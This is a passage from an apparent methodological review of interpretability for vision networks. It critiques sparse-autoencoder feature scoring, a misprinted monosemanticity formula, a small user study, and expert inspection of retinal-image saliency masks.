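| TopK | about 2,400 | 90% to 99% | 0.02 to 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Matching Pursuit | about 100 | 89% to 99% | 0.28 to 0.43 | 0.35 |

Good reconstruction didn't guarantee features that the language model could name and predict. Shuffling the captions reduced one SAE's score from 0.35 to about zero, so the test does detect something. The score was 0.33 with both a 4-billion-parameter language model and a 26-billion-parameter one, so a larger model didn't help much. The captions may limit the scores, because they describe colours and textures in general terms and omit much of the picture. In the last layer of DINOv2, the standard SAE's features scored 0.35, modestly higher than the 0.28 for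 the model's own units.

These results aren't a fair test of vision SAEs in general, because only one of the SAEs was sparse, and it got the best scores. The standard and TopK SAEs used several times as many active features as there were values to reconstruct (384 or 768).

The standard SAEs may also have learned little. The highest similarity between any two of their directions was 0.2111 for both the supervised transformer and SigLIP, on all three data sets. This exact match suggests that at least these two directions stayed at their random starting values, much as in the frozen-decoder SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues used as a control.

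### Measures that disagree

Chiaburu and colleagues also compared the autointerpretability score with six common measures of SAEs, including sparsity, reconstruction and the monosemanticity score. Only three pairs of measures had a correlation stronger than 0.6, and two of those correlations were the opposite of what they expected. For instance, they expected the directions in sparser SAEs to be closer to perpendicular, but the directions were more alike. The autointerpretability and monosemanticity scores did not correlate strongly with each other or with any other measure.

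They conclude that no single measure is enough to verify that features are interpretable. That is sensible, but some of the disagreement between measures comes from the measures themselves and the study's design. Sparsity took only about three values, one for each type of SAE, so its correlations mostly reflect differences between those types. Another measure, the share of feature pairs ever active in the same picture, was at its maximum in 23 of the 27 combinations, so it could hardly correlate with anything.

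The monosemanticity score has a more serious problem. The formula printed in the 2025 paper divides by the number of pairs instead of by their total weight, as in the formula above. The printed formula can't have produced that paper's scores of 1.00, because a score that high would require every picture to activate the feature fully. Chiaburu and colleagues nevertheless used this printed version.

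Suppose a feature is fully active on 10 parrot pictures out of 1,000, with a similarity of 0.9 between them, and inactive on the rest. Dividing by total weight gives 0.9, while dividing by the number of pairs, as the printed formula does, gives 0.00008. A feature that was fully active on all 1,000 pictures, with an average similarity of 0.01, would score 0.01 either way. The printed formula therefore gives higher scores to features that are active on every picture. This probably explains why the reported monosemanticity scores never exceeded 0.11, and why the sparsest SAEs scored lowest on this measure but highest on autointerpretability.

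### What the user study can support

To check the automated score against people, Chiaburu and colleagues gave 16 participants the same two tasks, with pictures instead of captions and a simpler scale from 0 to 2. The study used ten test pictures for each of two features, one for branches and one for water. Six of the 20 pictures didn't activate the feature, so no correlation could be computed for them. On the other 14, the language model's scores correlated with the participants' average scores at 0.62, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.13 to 0.87.

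That is compatible with anything from almost no relationship to a very close one. The pictures also fall into two groups, water and branches, and both the language model (0.88 against 0.66) and the participants (0.63 against 0.51) did better on water. This difference alone could produce some of the correlation. Both features have obvious names, so the study can't show whether automated and human scores agree for features that are hard to name, where an automated judge would be most useful.

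A high score doesn't guarantee a complete name. The language model named one feature "green vegetation", and the name scored 0.76. But in the pictures the model used to name it, a tile of blue sky activated the feature more strongly than a tile of grass.

### A name that fits a feature the model may not use

If a name got a perfect score, we could predict the feature's strength from captions. But the test doesn't involve the classifier's output, so the score would be the same if the classifier ignored the feature. The monosemanticity score and the test with edited bird pictures, both described earlier, also leave out the classifier's output.

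In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), some SAE features from a network that identifies aircraft matched recognisable aircraft patterns. Blurring the places where selected features were active reduced the evidence for the network's answer more than blurring random places. But suppressing the features themselves had much smaller effects and didn't change the network's final answers, perhaps because other features carried the same information. Someone who had seen only the features' names and the blurring test could easily have concluded that the network depended on those features.

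### Expert inspection of medical masks

Trędowicz and colleagues argue that expert judgement is particularly important for medical images. They applied SEAMS to a network trained on retinal photographs of premature babies, who can develop abnormal blood vessels that lead to blindness. The masks highlighted the path, twisting and width of vessels, and the boundary between the parts of the retina with and without vessels, all of which doctors also examine.

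They argue that a deletion test measures whether the highlighted pixels affect the network's output, but not whether those pixels show anything of medical interest. They present expert inspection as an addition to such tests, not a replacement. This is reasonable, because only someone who knows the disease can tell whether a highlighted ridge is a sign of it or a camera reflection. If masks kept highlighting the edge of the photograph, an expert would recognise a likely shortcut, which engineers could then test by changing the edge.

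An expert looking at a mask can't tell whether the network uses a vessel's width, its twisting or its colour, or whether another part of the retina would have been enough. Experts may also be too easily convinced, because vessels run through much of the retina and even a poorly placed mask may land on one. Trędowicz and colleagues describe example masks but don't report how experts rated them against any control. A stricter test would mix these masks with masks from a network with random weights and masks for wrong diagnoses, then ask ophthalmologists to tell the unlabelled masks apart.
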